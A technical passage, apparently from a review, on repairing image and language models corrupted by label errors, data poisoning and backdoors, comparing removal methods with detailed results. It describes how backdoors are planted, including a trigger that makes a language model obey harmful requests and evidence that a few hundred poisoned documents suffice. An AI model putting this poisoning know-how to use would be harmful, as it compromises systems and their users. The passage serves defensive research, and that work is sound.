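Kodge and colleagues found that setting α to 30,000 works well for artificial noise. A direction with 1% of the variation then keeps 99.7% of its strength, while one with a millionth keeps about 3%. The repair therefore suppresses directions that the trusted examples hardly use, on the assumption that the network uses some of them to fit wrong labels. Developers can build the change into the weights in a single update:

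new W = W U Λ Uᵀ

Here W is a layer's table of weights, U contains the directions, and Λ contains the values of λ.

On CIFAR-10 with 25% random label errors, the projection raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Retraining reached 92.5%, fine-tuning 85.2%, SCRUB 83.8% and SSD 79.5%. Across eight tests on CIFAR-10, the projection recovered about 40% of the accuracy lost to noise, but only about 19% on CIFAR-100. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, it gained 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points, but Kodge and colleagues did not report a retrained model for comparison.

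The projection's lead over fine-tuning depends partly on how much data the methods received. Kodge and colleagues fine-tuned on only 5,000 correctly labelled images. Santana and Cordeiro fine-tuned the same kind of network on the whole retain set and reached 92.1% accuracy with 20% random label errors. Developers who already have a good list of errors and the original data may therefore do better with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the projection is easier to tune. Kodge and colleagues tried 16 settings for it and about 675 for SCRUB, whose gradient-ascent steps made it unstable.

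Mozafari and colleagues repair a model without using any of its training data. They give random wrong labels to a small set of new images, fine-tune the faulty model on them and record how the weights change. They then subtract a multiple of this change from the faulty model's weights, which should reduce the effect of the old label errors. The method assumes that fitting random errors moves the weights in a similar direction even when the images differ. They report that it recovers much of the accuracy lost to label noise.

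### Dropping, correcting or leaving an example

None of the five methods Santana and Cordeiro compare uses the correct labels of the examples in the forget set, even if developers know them. Santana and Cordeiro put the accuracy of a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 at about 95%, while retraining without the images that had asymmetric label errors gave 93.3%. Correcting those labels instead of dropping the images might therefore raise accuracy by up to about two points.

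Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, make a theoretical case for changing labels even when the right one is unknown. They use influence functions and a small set of trusted examples to find training examples that raise the loss on new inputs. If a harmful example has the label "frog", they replace its loss, −log p, with −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for "frog". This teaches the model that the image is not a frog without specifying what it is. They then retrain the model on the changed data. To a first approximation,

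gain from relabelling = gain from dropping / (1 − p)

If p is 0.9, the estimated gain from relabelling is ten times that from dropping the example. Kong and colleagues also report that, on ten real datasets, relabelling outperformed methods that discard or downweight harmful examples. But the proof relies on influence estimates, which can be inaccurate in deep networks, and assumes that each example's effect is independent. The method can also mislabel a rare but correctly labelled example, such as a cockpit view of an airplane.

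False alarms are a strong reason to be careful about correcting labels automatically. Confident learning flagged roughly 990 images in the sample of 5,000 from Food-101N, but about 530 of them had correct labels. Dropping all 990 would reduce the share of wrong labels from about 19% to 12%. Replacing every flagged label with another class would create about 530 new errors and correct at most 460, so the number of wrong labels would rise from about 960 to at least 1,030.

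Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Is More Effective in Label Noise Cleaning, Correction or Filtering?*, similarly conclude from a theoretical error bound that correcting labels works better than dropping examples if both leave about the same share of wrong labels. They recommend correcting labels that are very likely to be wrong and dropping examples whose labels have a medium probability of being wrong. Badly chosen settings may also do less damage when developers drop examples than when they correct labels.

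Leaving a mislabelled example in is reasonable if it belongs to none of the categories and its label follows no pattern, or if the possible gain in accuracy is small. In Sugiura and colleagues' test with 10% flipped labels, for example, the original model was already 99.6% accurate. Developers can compare the original and repaired models on trusted test images, but they need many images to detect a small gain. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 73%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a gain of 1.8 points, as random relabelling produced on Food-101N, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

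## Does removal work when every poisoned example is known?

Even when every poisoned example is known, only retraining without them works reliably. In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods that use less compute than retraining. They gave each method all the poisoned examples as the forget set, and no method undid every attack they tried. Later tests with more conspicuous attacks had better results, so the outcome depends heavily on the kind of poison.

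Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for ten passes over 25,000 IMDb film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. Each removal method could use up to a tenth of the original compute, which meant ten passes for the images and one for the reviews. Four of the eight methods were fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent, SCRUB and SSD. Noisy fine-tuning adds random noise to every update, and NegGrad+ combines fine-tuning with gradient ascent. The other two methods change only the network's last three layers. One fine-tunes them and the other retrains them from scratch.

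### Poison that lowers accuracy everywhere

The indiscriminate attack altered between 750 and 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images so that the trained model would classify most images badly. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much each image could change and acknowledge that such an attack may not be realistic. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary test images after ten passes of repair. It leaves out SSD, for which they gave no results on this attack.

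| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| Retraining the last three layers | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| Noisy fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Retraining without the poisoned images gave 89.24% accuracy. Fine-tuning therefore recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and about 87% with 1,250. SCRUB also helped a good deal, contrary to the claim in the study's text that it completely failed against this attack. Both methods that changed only the last three layers made the model worse, and three others reduced its accuracy to chance.

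The study does not state how long the retrained models were trained. The retraining figure rises with the number of passes allowed for repair, from 87.04% at two passes to 89.24% at ten, so the 89.24% most likely comes from ten passes from scratch, not the original 100. If so, a developer with enough compute for ten passes would get a better result by retraining from scratch than by fine-tuning the poisoned model, and the same holds at two passes, where fine-tuning reached only 83.67%. This reading isn't certain, because reaching 87% in two passes would be unusually fast for a network that starts from random weights. Retrained networks in the study's other CIFAR-10 tests scored about 90%, which suggests that longer training would not have widened the gap by much.

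The comparison may also understate what fine-tuning can do. The repair runs used very small learning rates, and accuracy was still rising slowly after ten passes.

### Targeted attacks and backdoors

Fine-tuning worked much less well against Witches' Brew, the targeted attack that leaves every label correct. Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 750 images and checked whether the model still misclassified the attacker's chosen picture after the repair. Fine-tuning either the whole model or only its last three layers kept accuracy high but did little or nothing to correct the misclassification. Retraining the last three layers did no better. Gradient ascent removed some of the poison's effect, but accuracy fell by well over ten percentage points.

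These results cover only the test pictures on which the attack fooled the network, roughly 30% of 100 chosen at random. The others could not be used to test whether a repair had succeeded.

For GPT-2, the trigger was the word "Disney", which appears in 355 of the training reviews and 58 of the test reviews. No method removed this backdoor either. Retraining the last three layers gave the model a test accuracy of zero and an attack success rate of 100%. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that retraining those layers from scratch ruined the model's ability to produce text. A model in that state would be unlikely to give the attacker's answer every time, so the 100% may come from counting every wrong answer as a success.

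### A test that uses hidden noise

Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a harmless-looking example has left a trace in the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore designed a poison whose only purpose is to make such traces measurable. For images, the test works like this:

1. Choose 750 training images and add random noise to each one. Every pixel value gets its own draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. Leave the labels alone and keep a record of the noise, ξ.
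2. Train the model on the full training set, then run a removal method with the 750 noisy images as the forget set.
3. For each of those images, take the original version without noise and compute the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. It shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly.
4. Compute a score that measures how far the gradient lines up with the noise:

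score = (g · ξ) / (ε × length of g)

If the noise has not influenced the model, g and ξ are independent, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model has trained on the noisy image, its loss on that image is low, so the loss tends to fall from the original image towards the noisy one. The gradient then points slightly away from the noise, which makes the average score negative.

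In one run, freshly drawn noise had an average score of 0.013, and the noise used in training had an average of −0.346. After noisy fine-tuning, the average for the training noise was still −0.234. That is more than six standard errors from zero, since the standard error for 750 images is about 0.037.

The results can also be expressed as a detection rate. The tester sets a threshold that fresh noise would pass only 1% of the time and counts how many of the training images pass it. If the average has shifted by μ, the expected share is

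detection rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x. A shift of 0.346 gives 2.4%, and no shift gives 1%. The table shows measured rates for ResNet-18.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| Retraining the last three layers | 88.8 | 2.6 |
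| NegGrad+ | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1 | 1.8 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 87.3 | 1.5 |
| Retraining | 89.9 | 1.0 (expected) |

Noisy fine-tuning came closest to full removal but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Plain fine-tuning had no measurable effect. SSD failed at every setting that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried.

The test was less informative for GPT-2, where the noise was added to the numbers that represent each word. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned, the detection rate before any repair was only 11.9% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, so there was little to remove. With 2.5% poisoned, it was 14.3%. Noisy fine-tuning reduced that to 11.0% and SCRUB to 13.0%, but both methods left accuracy about seven points below the retrained model's.

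The hidden noise doesn't noticeably harm the model's answers. A failed test is therefore good evidence that a method doesn't meet the formal standard for deletion, but weaker evidence that it fails to repair the model.

### Why membership tests missed the failures

Researchers usually check deletion with a membership test, most often one that looks at the loss:

guess "member" if the loss on the example ≤ τ

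Here τ is a threshold the tester chooses. After perfect removal, the test should flag deleted examples no more often than examples the model never saw. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran this test alongside their own at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Most of the eight methods seemed to have worked according to the membership test.

The membership test gave such good results because it could barely recognise training examples even before any removal. At low false-alarm rates, it picked out trained and untrained images about equally often. A network that classifies well has a low loss on most new photographs too, so a threshold strict enough to exclude 99% of them also excludes nearly all the training images. The result then looks like perfect removal even if the method has removed nothing. Stronger membership tests require training hundreds of comparison models. The noise test needs only one because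 the tester knows which pattern to look for.

Different membership tests can also contradict each other. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a benchmark of 23 methods, removed 1,000 images of one class from a CIFAR-10 model and applied five versions of the test. One version checks only whether the model classifies an image correctly, and another uses its confidence in the correct class. For a retrained model, the correctness version classified 6.6% of the removed images as unseen, and the confidence version 13.7%. For the method Bad Teacher, the figures were 0.4% and 100%, so the correctness version indicates that the method did almost nothing, while the confidence version indicates that it went much further than retraining.

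### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary ones do. A removal method would then have to move the parameters further to undo the change, and could run out of compute before it finished. To check this, they trained logistic regression models on ResNet-18 features, with and without 384 poisoned images, and measured the distance between the resulting parameters. They did the same with 384 random clean images. Both indiscriminate and targeted poison moved the parameters considerably further than the clean images did.

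Distance from the retrained model means less in a deep network, because many different sets of weights can behave alike. In tests by Li and colleagues, SSD and another method produced models equally far from the retrained one (0.0208 on their scale), but one was 82.4% accurate and the other 91.5%.

Their other explanation is that the gradient from clean data can only push the parameters in directions that matter to that data. For instance, a linear model might have two inputs, the second of which is zero in every clean example. The gradient for the second parameter is then the error multiplied by zero, so clean training never changes it. If a poisoned example has set that parameter to a harmful value, fine-tuning on clean data will leave it there.

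Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this idea with linear regression on 10,000 artificial examples of 1,000 numbers each, to which they added 1,000 poisoned examples. Clean training moved the parameters in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one needed to undo the poison. For comparison, they removed enough random clean examples to require a shift of the same size, and clean training then moved the parameters in a direction much closer to the one needed.

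The result may follow from how the artificial data was designed. Only the first 50 of the 1,000 numbers varied much, and the other 950 had a variance 10,000 times smaller. Clean training corrects errors in those 950 directions extremely slowly, so poison that uses them is bound to persist. The experiment doesn't show whether a deep network trained on photographs has similar unused directions.

This explanation also conflicts with the results on CIFAR-10. The regression experiment used indiscriminate poison, the only kind that fine-tuning on clean images largely repaired in the deep network. Fine-tuning could not have recovered 80% of the lost accuracy if the damage in that network had been almost perpendicular to the clean gradients. The explanation fits backdoors better, since clean images contain no trigger. It also implies that a method has to use the poisoned examples themselves. That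 may be necessary, but it isn't enough, because gradient ascent uses only those examples and still fails.

### More conspicuous attacks

Li and colleagues also gave each method a complete list of the poisoned images, but their attacks were cruder. For the backdoor, they put a 4 × 4 pixel patch in the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, and labelled them all "airplane". Most of the methods, including SSD and SCRUB, lowered the attack success rate and kept accuracy high. The retrained model's attack success rate was about 10%, because a tenth of the test images actually show airplanes.

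Five methods failed. One made the model label every image "airplane", which left it with 10% accuracy and an attack success rate near 100%. The other four were entries in a public unlearning competition in 2023, and the lowest known attack success rate among them after repair was 35%. Li and colleagues did not report corrected accuracy for any method, so their results don't show whether the repaired models recognise a ship with a patch as a ship.

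They also swapped labels between five pairs of classes, such as airplanes with trucks and cats with frogs. With 2,500 swapped labels, SCRUB and SalUn were among the most effective methods. SSD made the model forget the wrong labels but damaged its accuracy. Several other methods raised accuracy on the affected classes, but the model still gave many of the swapped labels for images in the forget set. With 5,000 swapped labels, one of these methods, which prunes small weights during fine-tuning, gave the best balance of accuracy and removal.

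SSD's success on the patch does not contradict its failure on hidden noise. A visible patch with a consistent wrong label teaches the network a simple rule that SSD can target, while faint changes to correctly labelled images do not. Pawelczyk and colleagues likewise say that SSD did better in earlier studies because their own attacks were more adversarial. The two studies also poisoned different shares of the data, 10% in one and 1.5% in the other, and nobody has varied these factors separately.

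### Recovering lost facts in a language model

Removing a false answer doesn't necessarily bring back the true one. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (*RESTOR*, 2024) tested this with Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, and 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. The original model got 65.84% of the facts right. They trained it further on 3,000 passages written by GPT-4, each containing five false facts about one person, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. In some versions, each passage also included one to five true facts about unrelated subjects.

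The removal methods received all of these passages but no correct facts about the people. Gradient ascent works as it does for images. The divergence method pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from those of the corrupted model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises, for each word or word fragment,

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is its current probability divided by its probability in the corrupted model, and β is a setting. At the start r is 1, and the push on the logarithm of the probability is as strong as in gradient ascent. It weakens as the probability falls. With β at 1, it has dropped to 18% of its initial strength by the time the probability is a tenth of what it was, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing equally hard. The table gives the percentage of facts that each model got right.

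| True facts added per passage | Corrupted model | Gradient ascent | Divergence | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46 | 49.32 | 62.10 | 63.12 |
| 1 | 50.71 | 42.17 | 45.16 | 64.92 |
| 3 | 50.36 | 34.85 | 47.52 | 63.95 |
| 5 | 44.45 | 38.03 | 44.65 | 63.91 |

NPO restored nearly all the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent made every model worse. For the version with four added facts, Rezaei and colleagues found that NPO brought back the right answer to 73% of the questions that corruption had turned from right to wrong. Gradient ascent did so for 21% and replaced the false answer with a new wrong one for 66%. It also lost 32% of the answers that the corrupted model still had right, compared with 4% for NPO.

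The contents of the forget set also mattered. When its passages contained only the false facts, the divergence method raised the last model in the table to 58.74% instead of 44.65%. NPO did about equally well either way. Even NPO was better at restoring facts the original model had known reliably, such as citizenship, than harder ones, such as cause of death.

NPO could restore these facts only because the original model had already learned them and the false passages had not erased them. The set-up made this fairly easy, because the model learned the false facts in a short round of later training that changed only a small set of added parameters and left the original weights frozen. The removal methods adjusted the same kind of added parameters. A developer in this position could discard the additions and have the original model back. Rezaei and colleagues also used a tenth of the true facts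 to tune the methods, which a developer without trusted answers couldn't do.

None of the methods worked on another kind of corruption. Rezaei and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with the names of five of the famous people, so that every "John", for example, became "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on these people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. After removal, it was between 28% and 32% with all three methods.

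### Attacks that exploit deletion

Outsiders who can supply data and later request its deletion can attack the removal procedure itself. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes such an attack on the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues, which corrects a linear model quickly but has to retrain it once the accumulated error passes a limit. The attacker makes small changes to their own data so that removing it reaches that limit much sooner than usual, then requests deletion. This raises the owner's computing bill and need not change the model's answers.

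Suppose retraining takes 1,000 times as much computation as a quick correction, roughly the ratio Guo and colleagues found. If one deletion in 10,000 leads to retraining, the average deletion takes about 1.1 times as much computation as a quick correction. If the attacker raises that rate to one in 100, it takes about 11 times as much. Marchant and colleagues designed the attack for linear models whose owners promise certified deletion. Someone repairing a fault is less vulnerable to it because they choose what to remove and usually don't need the certificate.

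Jimmy Di and others described a different attack in 2022, in which the poison takes effect only after a deletion. The attacker supplies poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. Later the attacker asks the owner to delete the cancelling examples, and the model begins to fail. A better removal method would not prevent this, because retraining without the deleted examples also activates the poison. Developers could trigger the same failure by accident if a detector flagged the cancelling examples but missed the poisoned ones, which is a reason to retest a model after every removal.

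## What if only some of the corrupted examples are known?

Even retraining can fail when developers have found only some of the corrupted examples. In 2024, Goel and colleagues measured how much of the corruption developers have to find for retraining and four faster methods to repair a model.

### The 2024 experiments

Goel and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue labelled by whether they show cancer that has spread. They tested a backdoor triggered by a few white pixels on all three datasets. On the two CIFAR datasets, they also tested a second kind of corruption, swapping the labels of two classes (cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, maples and oaks in CIFAR-100).

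In the main tests, 1% of the training data was corrupt, but the swap of cats and dogs covered 10% because smaller swaps had no clear effect on new images. Each method received a random sample of the corrupted examples as its forget set, ranging from 10% to 100% of them in steps of 10 percentage points. The methods were retraining, fine-tuning, SCRUB, Bad Teacher and SSD, which shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole.

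Retraining did not improve corrected accuracy on the backdoor when developers had found less than 80% of the poisoned images, and Goel and colleagues report that even 80% was not enough. Removing 80% of them from CIFAR-10 leaves 100 poisoned images among 49,600, or about 0.2%. Fine-tuning, SCRUB and Bad Teacher also did poorly until nearly all the poisoned images were identified. SSD removed the backdoor with only 10% (50 images) identified. The pattern was similar when 0.2% or 2% of the training data carried the trigger.

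SSD also reduced retain accuracy the most in three of the four settings. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the identified fractions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, trigger | CIFAR-100, trigger | CIFAR-10, swapped labels | CIFAR-100, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 |
| SCRUB | +0.69 | +0.09 | −3.27 | −0.06 |
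| Bad Teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| SSD | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 |

SSD reduced the backdoored CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on ordinary images from 90.5% to about 82%. That is a large loss for removing a fault that affects only images with the trigger, although it may be acceptable if an attacker is already using the backdoor. SSD was the fastest method, taking 1.8 minutes compared with 50 for retraining.

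On swapped labels, SSD did not improve corrected accuracy, whatever fraction of them was identified. Retraining improved it steadily as that fraction rose, because removing each swapped label makes the remaining cat and dog labels slightly more consistent. Fine-tuning did better than SCRUB on swapped labels and worse on the trigger, so no method handled both kinds of corruption.

SCRUB repaired the backdoor with far fewer known examples on PCam than it needed on CIFAR-10. This is because PCam has only two classes, so moving the model away from the wrong answer leaves only the correct one.

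Goel and colleagues also found that when they swapped only a few labels, the model's answers on new images barely changed, but it still gave the wrong labels to the affected training images. Ordinary tests would miss this fault, so they recommend testing a repaired model on both kinds of images.

### Why SSD removes triggers but not swapped labels

SSD chooses weights by an importance ratio, which Goel and colleagues plotted for every weight in the network. With the trigger, a few weights had ratios of around 800, far above the rest. With swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200 and there was no comparable group of outliers.

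This fits the idea that a trigger depends on a few weights, while confusion between two classes is spread over many weights that the model also needs. A sample of 50 poisoned images is enough to identify the trigger's weights because the trigger works through the same ones in every poisoned image.

### Why a few leftovers are enough

A backdoor survives retraining if the examples that developers missed would have been enough to plant it. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 100 poisoned images could plant one. If an attacker inserts N poisoned examples, a backdoor needs at least m of them, and developers find a fraction f, retraining works only if

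(1 − f) × N < m, or f > 1 − m/N

If m is 100 and N is 500, developers have to find more than 80% of the poisoned images, which matches the result for retraining. If there were 1,000 poisoned images, they would have to find more than 90%.

The formula matters most if m stays the same as training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

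The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

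Souly and colleagues got similar results in further tests. They taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

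Suppose an attacker plants 5,000 such documents. Developers would have to find more than 95% of them to leave fewer than 250, and 98% to leave 100, the number at which the attack failed. Finding a high percentage can therefore give false reassurance, because the attack's success depends on how many poisoned documents remain, which developers don't know.

This calculation is an extrapolation, because the experiments planted backdoors but did not test removing them. They cover simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive later training for helpfulness and safety. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at rates that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The number of poisoned examples needed isn't perfectly constant, since it rose when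 many of them appeared in the same training batch.

### Potion: SSD for contaminated data

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, attribute the damage that SSD does to two problems and change the method to deal with each.

The first is that a ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose a weight has an importance of 1 on the forget set and 0.5 on the training data. The ratio is 2, so SSD should leave the weight alone. If an estimation error turns the 0.5 into 0.01, the ratio becomes 100 and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs. Potion makes such extreme values rarer by defining importance as

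importance of weight i = average of |slope of ‖f(x)‖ with respect to weight i|

Here f(x) is the vector of scores that the model gives to the classes for input x, and ‖f(x)‖ is its length. An earlier variant of SSD used the squared length. The slope of the squared length is 2‖f(x)‖ times the slope of the length, so an image whose score vector has length 10 would count five times as much as one whose score vector has length 2. Potion's version removes this weighting. It also needs no labels, which helps when some of them are wrong.

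The second problem is deciding how aggressively to apply the method. Developers would normally stop before accuracy on the retain set falls, but here the retain set contains poisoned images. As the backdoor disappears, the model starts to classify a ship with white pixels as a ship. The image is still labeled "airplane", so accuracy measured against the labels falls even though the repair is working.

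Potion therefore monitors only the forget set. It starts with a very small change to the model, makes each further attempt 10% stronger, and stops when accuracy on the forget set, measured against the wrong labels, drops below 20% of its starting value. The target isn't zero because about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images actually show airplanes, so "airplane" is the right answer for them and a good repair leaves it unchanged. Goel and colleagues had chosen settings partly by how many answers on the forget set changed, and Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this explains some of SSD's sudden losses of up to 20 points.

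They repeated the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. The table averages the results over all identified fractions from 10% to 100%. "Healed" means corrected accuracy as a percentage of that of a model retrained without any of the poison.

| Method | Healed (%) | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.24 | 0 |
| Retraining | 40.68 | +0.04 |
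| SSD | 83.41 | −5.68 |
| Potion | 93.72 | −1.41 |

Retraining's average combines near-total failure when few of the corrupted examples are known with complete success when all are known. Potion's results varied much less. It took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 for retraining. Given a single poisoned image, Potion still healed 68% of the poison on average, although this varied a lot between tests, while SSD had no effect.

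On Imagenette, with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), Potion healed 97% for the white corner but 81% for a faint wave pattern spread over the whole picture. The wave pattern was probably harder to remove because it shares more weights with ordinary image features than the white corner does. On the full ImageNet, Potion healed 71% even for the white corner.

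Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup left out swapped labels because they argue that such examples have nothing in common for a method to remove. This is true of random errors but less convincing for mislabeled cats and dogs, where the errors follow a pattern. Later tests confirmed, however, that Potion fails in that case too.

### REM: moving the corruption into spare units

Stefan Schoepf, the first author of *Potion*, then worked with a larger team on a method for both triggers and label errors. Schoepf and colleagues presented it, as REM, at the ICLR conference in 2026. REM assumes that any training on the contaminated data will bring some of the corruption back, and tries to control where in the network it goes:

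1. Add new units with random weights to the layers of the faulty network.
2. Weaken the corruption in the original units with negative preference optimisation (NPO), using only the forget set. Stop when the original units give fewer than 20% of the forget set its wrong labels. This also damages the model's other answers.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the forget set. Every example passes through all the original units and a fifth of the new ones. The fifth is random for most examples but identical for everything in the forget set. NPO continues on the original units to keep the corruption from returning there.
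4. Delete the new units.

Because all the known corrupted examples share the same new units, those units learn the trigger strongly, while the original units relearn the ordinary task from the clean data. A poisoned image that developers missed gets a random fifth of the new units, so on average a fifth of the shared units are active for it too. If those shared units already produce the answer "airplane" when they detect the trigger, training pushes the original units less to relearn the link between the two.

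Schoepf and colleagues tested this on a backdoor with half of the poisoned images identified. Before the repair, the original units gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images. After five passes through the data, the enlarged network still gave that label to most of them, but the original units alone gave it to about 10%, so deleting the new units removed the backdoor.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images and three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels, swapped cat and dog labels, and a trigger. Each method's score is its accuracy on the corrupted training images, measured against their true labels, times its accuracy on clean test images. The table gives scores in percent for a full-size network and one with half the capacity, averaged over the three kinds of corruption and ten values for the fraction of corrupted images identified.

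| Method | Half capacity | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31.7 | 13.8 |
| Potion | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Bad Teacher | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| SCRUB | 42.7 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Retraining | 48.5 | 40.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.5 | 44.2 |
| NPO | 56.4 | 47.2 |
| REM | 73.4 | 59.7 |

REM leads by a wide margin at both sizes. Scores are mostly lower at full capacity because a larger network memorises more of the wrong labels. The lead was smaller on a vision transformer trained to read house numbers, where REM scored 73.3 and gradient ascent scored 67.1. The results cover only image classifiers.

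The score favours methods that correct random label errors, since it measures answers on the corrupted training images. Schoepf and colleagues found that, for random errors, those answers do little to predict how the model classifies new images. Developers who care only about new inputs would therefore gain less from REM than the averages suggest. The redirection step also contributes less than its prominence implies. Removing it lowered the score only from 73.4 to 69.8, so much of the improvement comes from combining NPO with ordinary training.

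### CUTS: repair without the training data

Potion and REM both need at least one corrupted training example. The method that Mozafari and colleagues use to repair label noise without any training data, called CUTS and published in November 2025, also works on backdoors. It requires developers to know what kind of corruption to expect. For a backdoor, they collect new images, add the trigger and label them all with the attacker's class. Fine-tuning the faulty model on these images makes the backdoor stronger. CUTS then moves the weights the opposite way:

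new θ = θ − α × (θ after fine-tuning − θ)

If a weight is 0.50 in the faulty model and 0.56 after fine-tuning, an α of 2 sets it to 0.38. For a backdoor, CUTS uses the smallest α at which the model assigns at most 1% of the new images to the attacker's class.

This kind of test doesn't work for label noise, because there is no single wrong answer to look for. Mozafari and colleagues instead check whether images with similar features get the same predicted class. Noise blurs the boundaries between classes, so they choose the α that gives the most agreement among similar images. They add a penalty to rule out models that reach agreement by predicting only a few classes.

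CUTS was tested on CLIP, a large pretrained image network, with a trigger added to 2%, 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images. The score was test accuracy multiplied by the share of poisoned training images that the model no longer gave the attacker's label. CUTS averaged 90.3, compared with 94.5 for a model trained only on the clean data. Potion averaged 54.5, and fine-tuning on clean images scored zero because it left the backdoor untouched.

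The average doesn't show that Potion did best of all with 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, where it kept accuracy at 98.4% and cut the attack success rate to 0.9%. With 10% poisoned, its accuracy fell to 10.5%, about the same as guessing. The ratios that SSD and Potion use may explain this. A weight that matters only to the trigger has a ratio of 50 when 2% of the training images contain the trigger, but only 5 when 20% do, so it no longer stands out.

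CUTS was much weaker on label noise in networks that had not been pretrained, recovering about 35% of the accuracy lost to the noise. Fine-tuning on a similar number of correctly labelled images recovered 31%. Mozafari and colleagues found that pretraining makes the effects of corruption and ordinary learning easier to separate in the weights.

CUTS also needs information that can be hard to get. In the backdoor tests, the new images carried the attacker's exact trigger, but developers might have only an approximation, such as a trigger reconstructed with Neural Cleanse.

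### Where each method works

Schoepf and colleagues classify repair tasks along two axes. The horizontal axis is the fraction of corrupted examples that have been identified, increasing from left to right. The vertical axis is how regular the corruption is, from random wrong labels at the bottom, through swapped classes, to triggers at the top.

Retraining, fine-tuning and SCRUB work at the right-hand edge, where developers know all the corrupted examples. As the fraction they know falls, retraining gets worse gradually along the bottom and fails suddenly along the top.

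SSD and Potion work in a strip along the top at almost any identified fraction, but they fail lower down, even at the right-hand edge. Newatia and colleagues describe corrective unlearning as harder when a smaller fraction is identified. That is true of most methods, but much less so of SSD and Potion. Gradient ascent also does better near the top than near the bottom.

Another method, example-tied dropout, has to be in place during the original training. It gives each example its own small set of extra units, which tend to absorb whatever is peculiar to that example, such as a random wrong label. Removing those units after training corrects many random errors without a list of corrupted examples. It doesn't remove a trigger, because many examples share the trigger and the network learns it in its ordinary units.

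REM is the only one of these methods that does fairly well across the whole map. Developers who know they face a small trigger may still prefer Potion because it is simpler and takes seconds. CUTS uses no forget set from the training data, so it belongs beyond the map's left edge. It is strong at the top and weaker towards the bottom.

### Are the known examples a fair sample?

Nearly all of these tests give the method a random sample of the corruption, or an exact imitation of it. To get a random sample of 50 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, developers would have to inspect about 5,000 randomly chosen training images, which is feasible.

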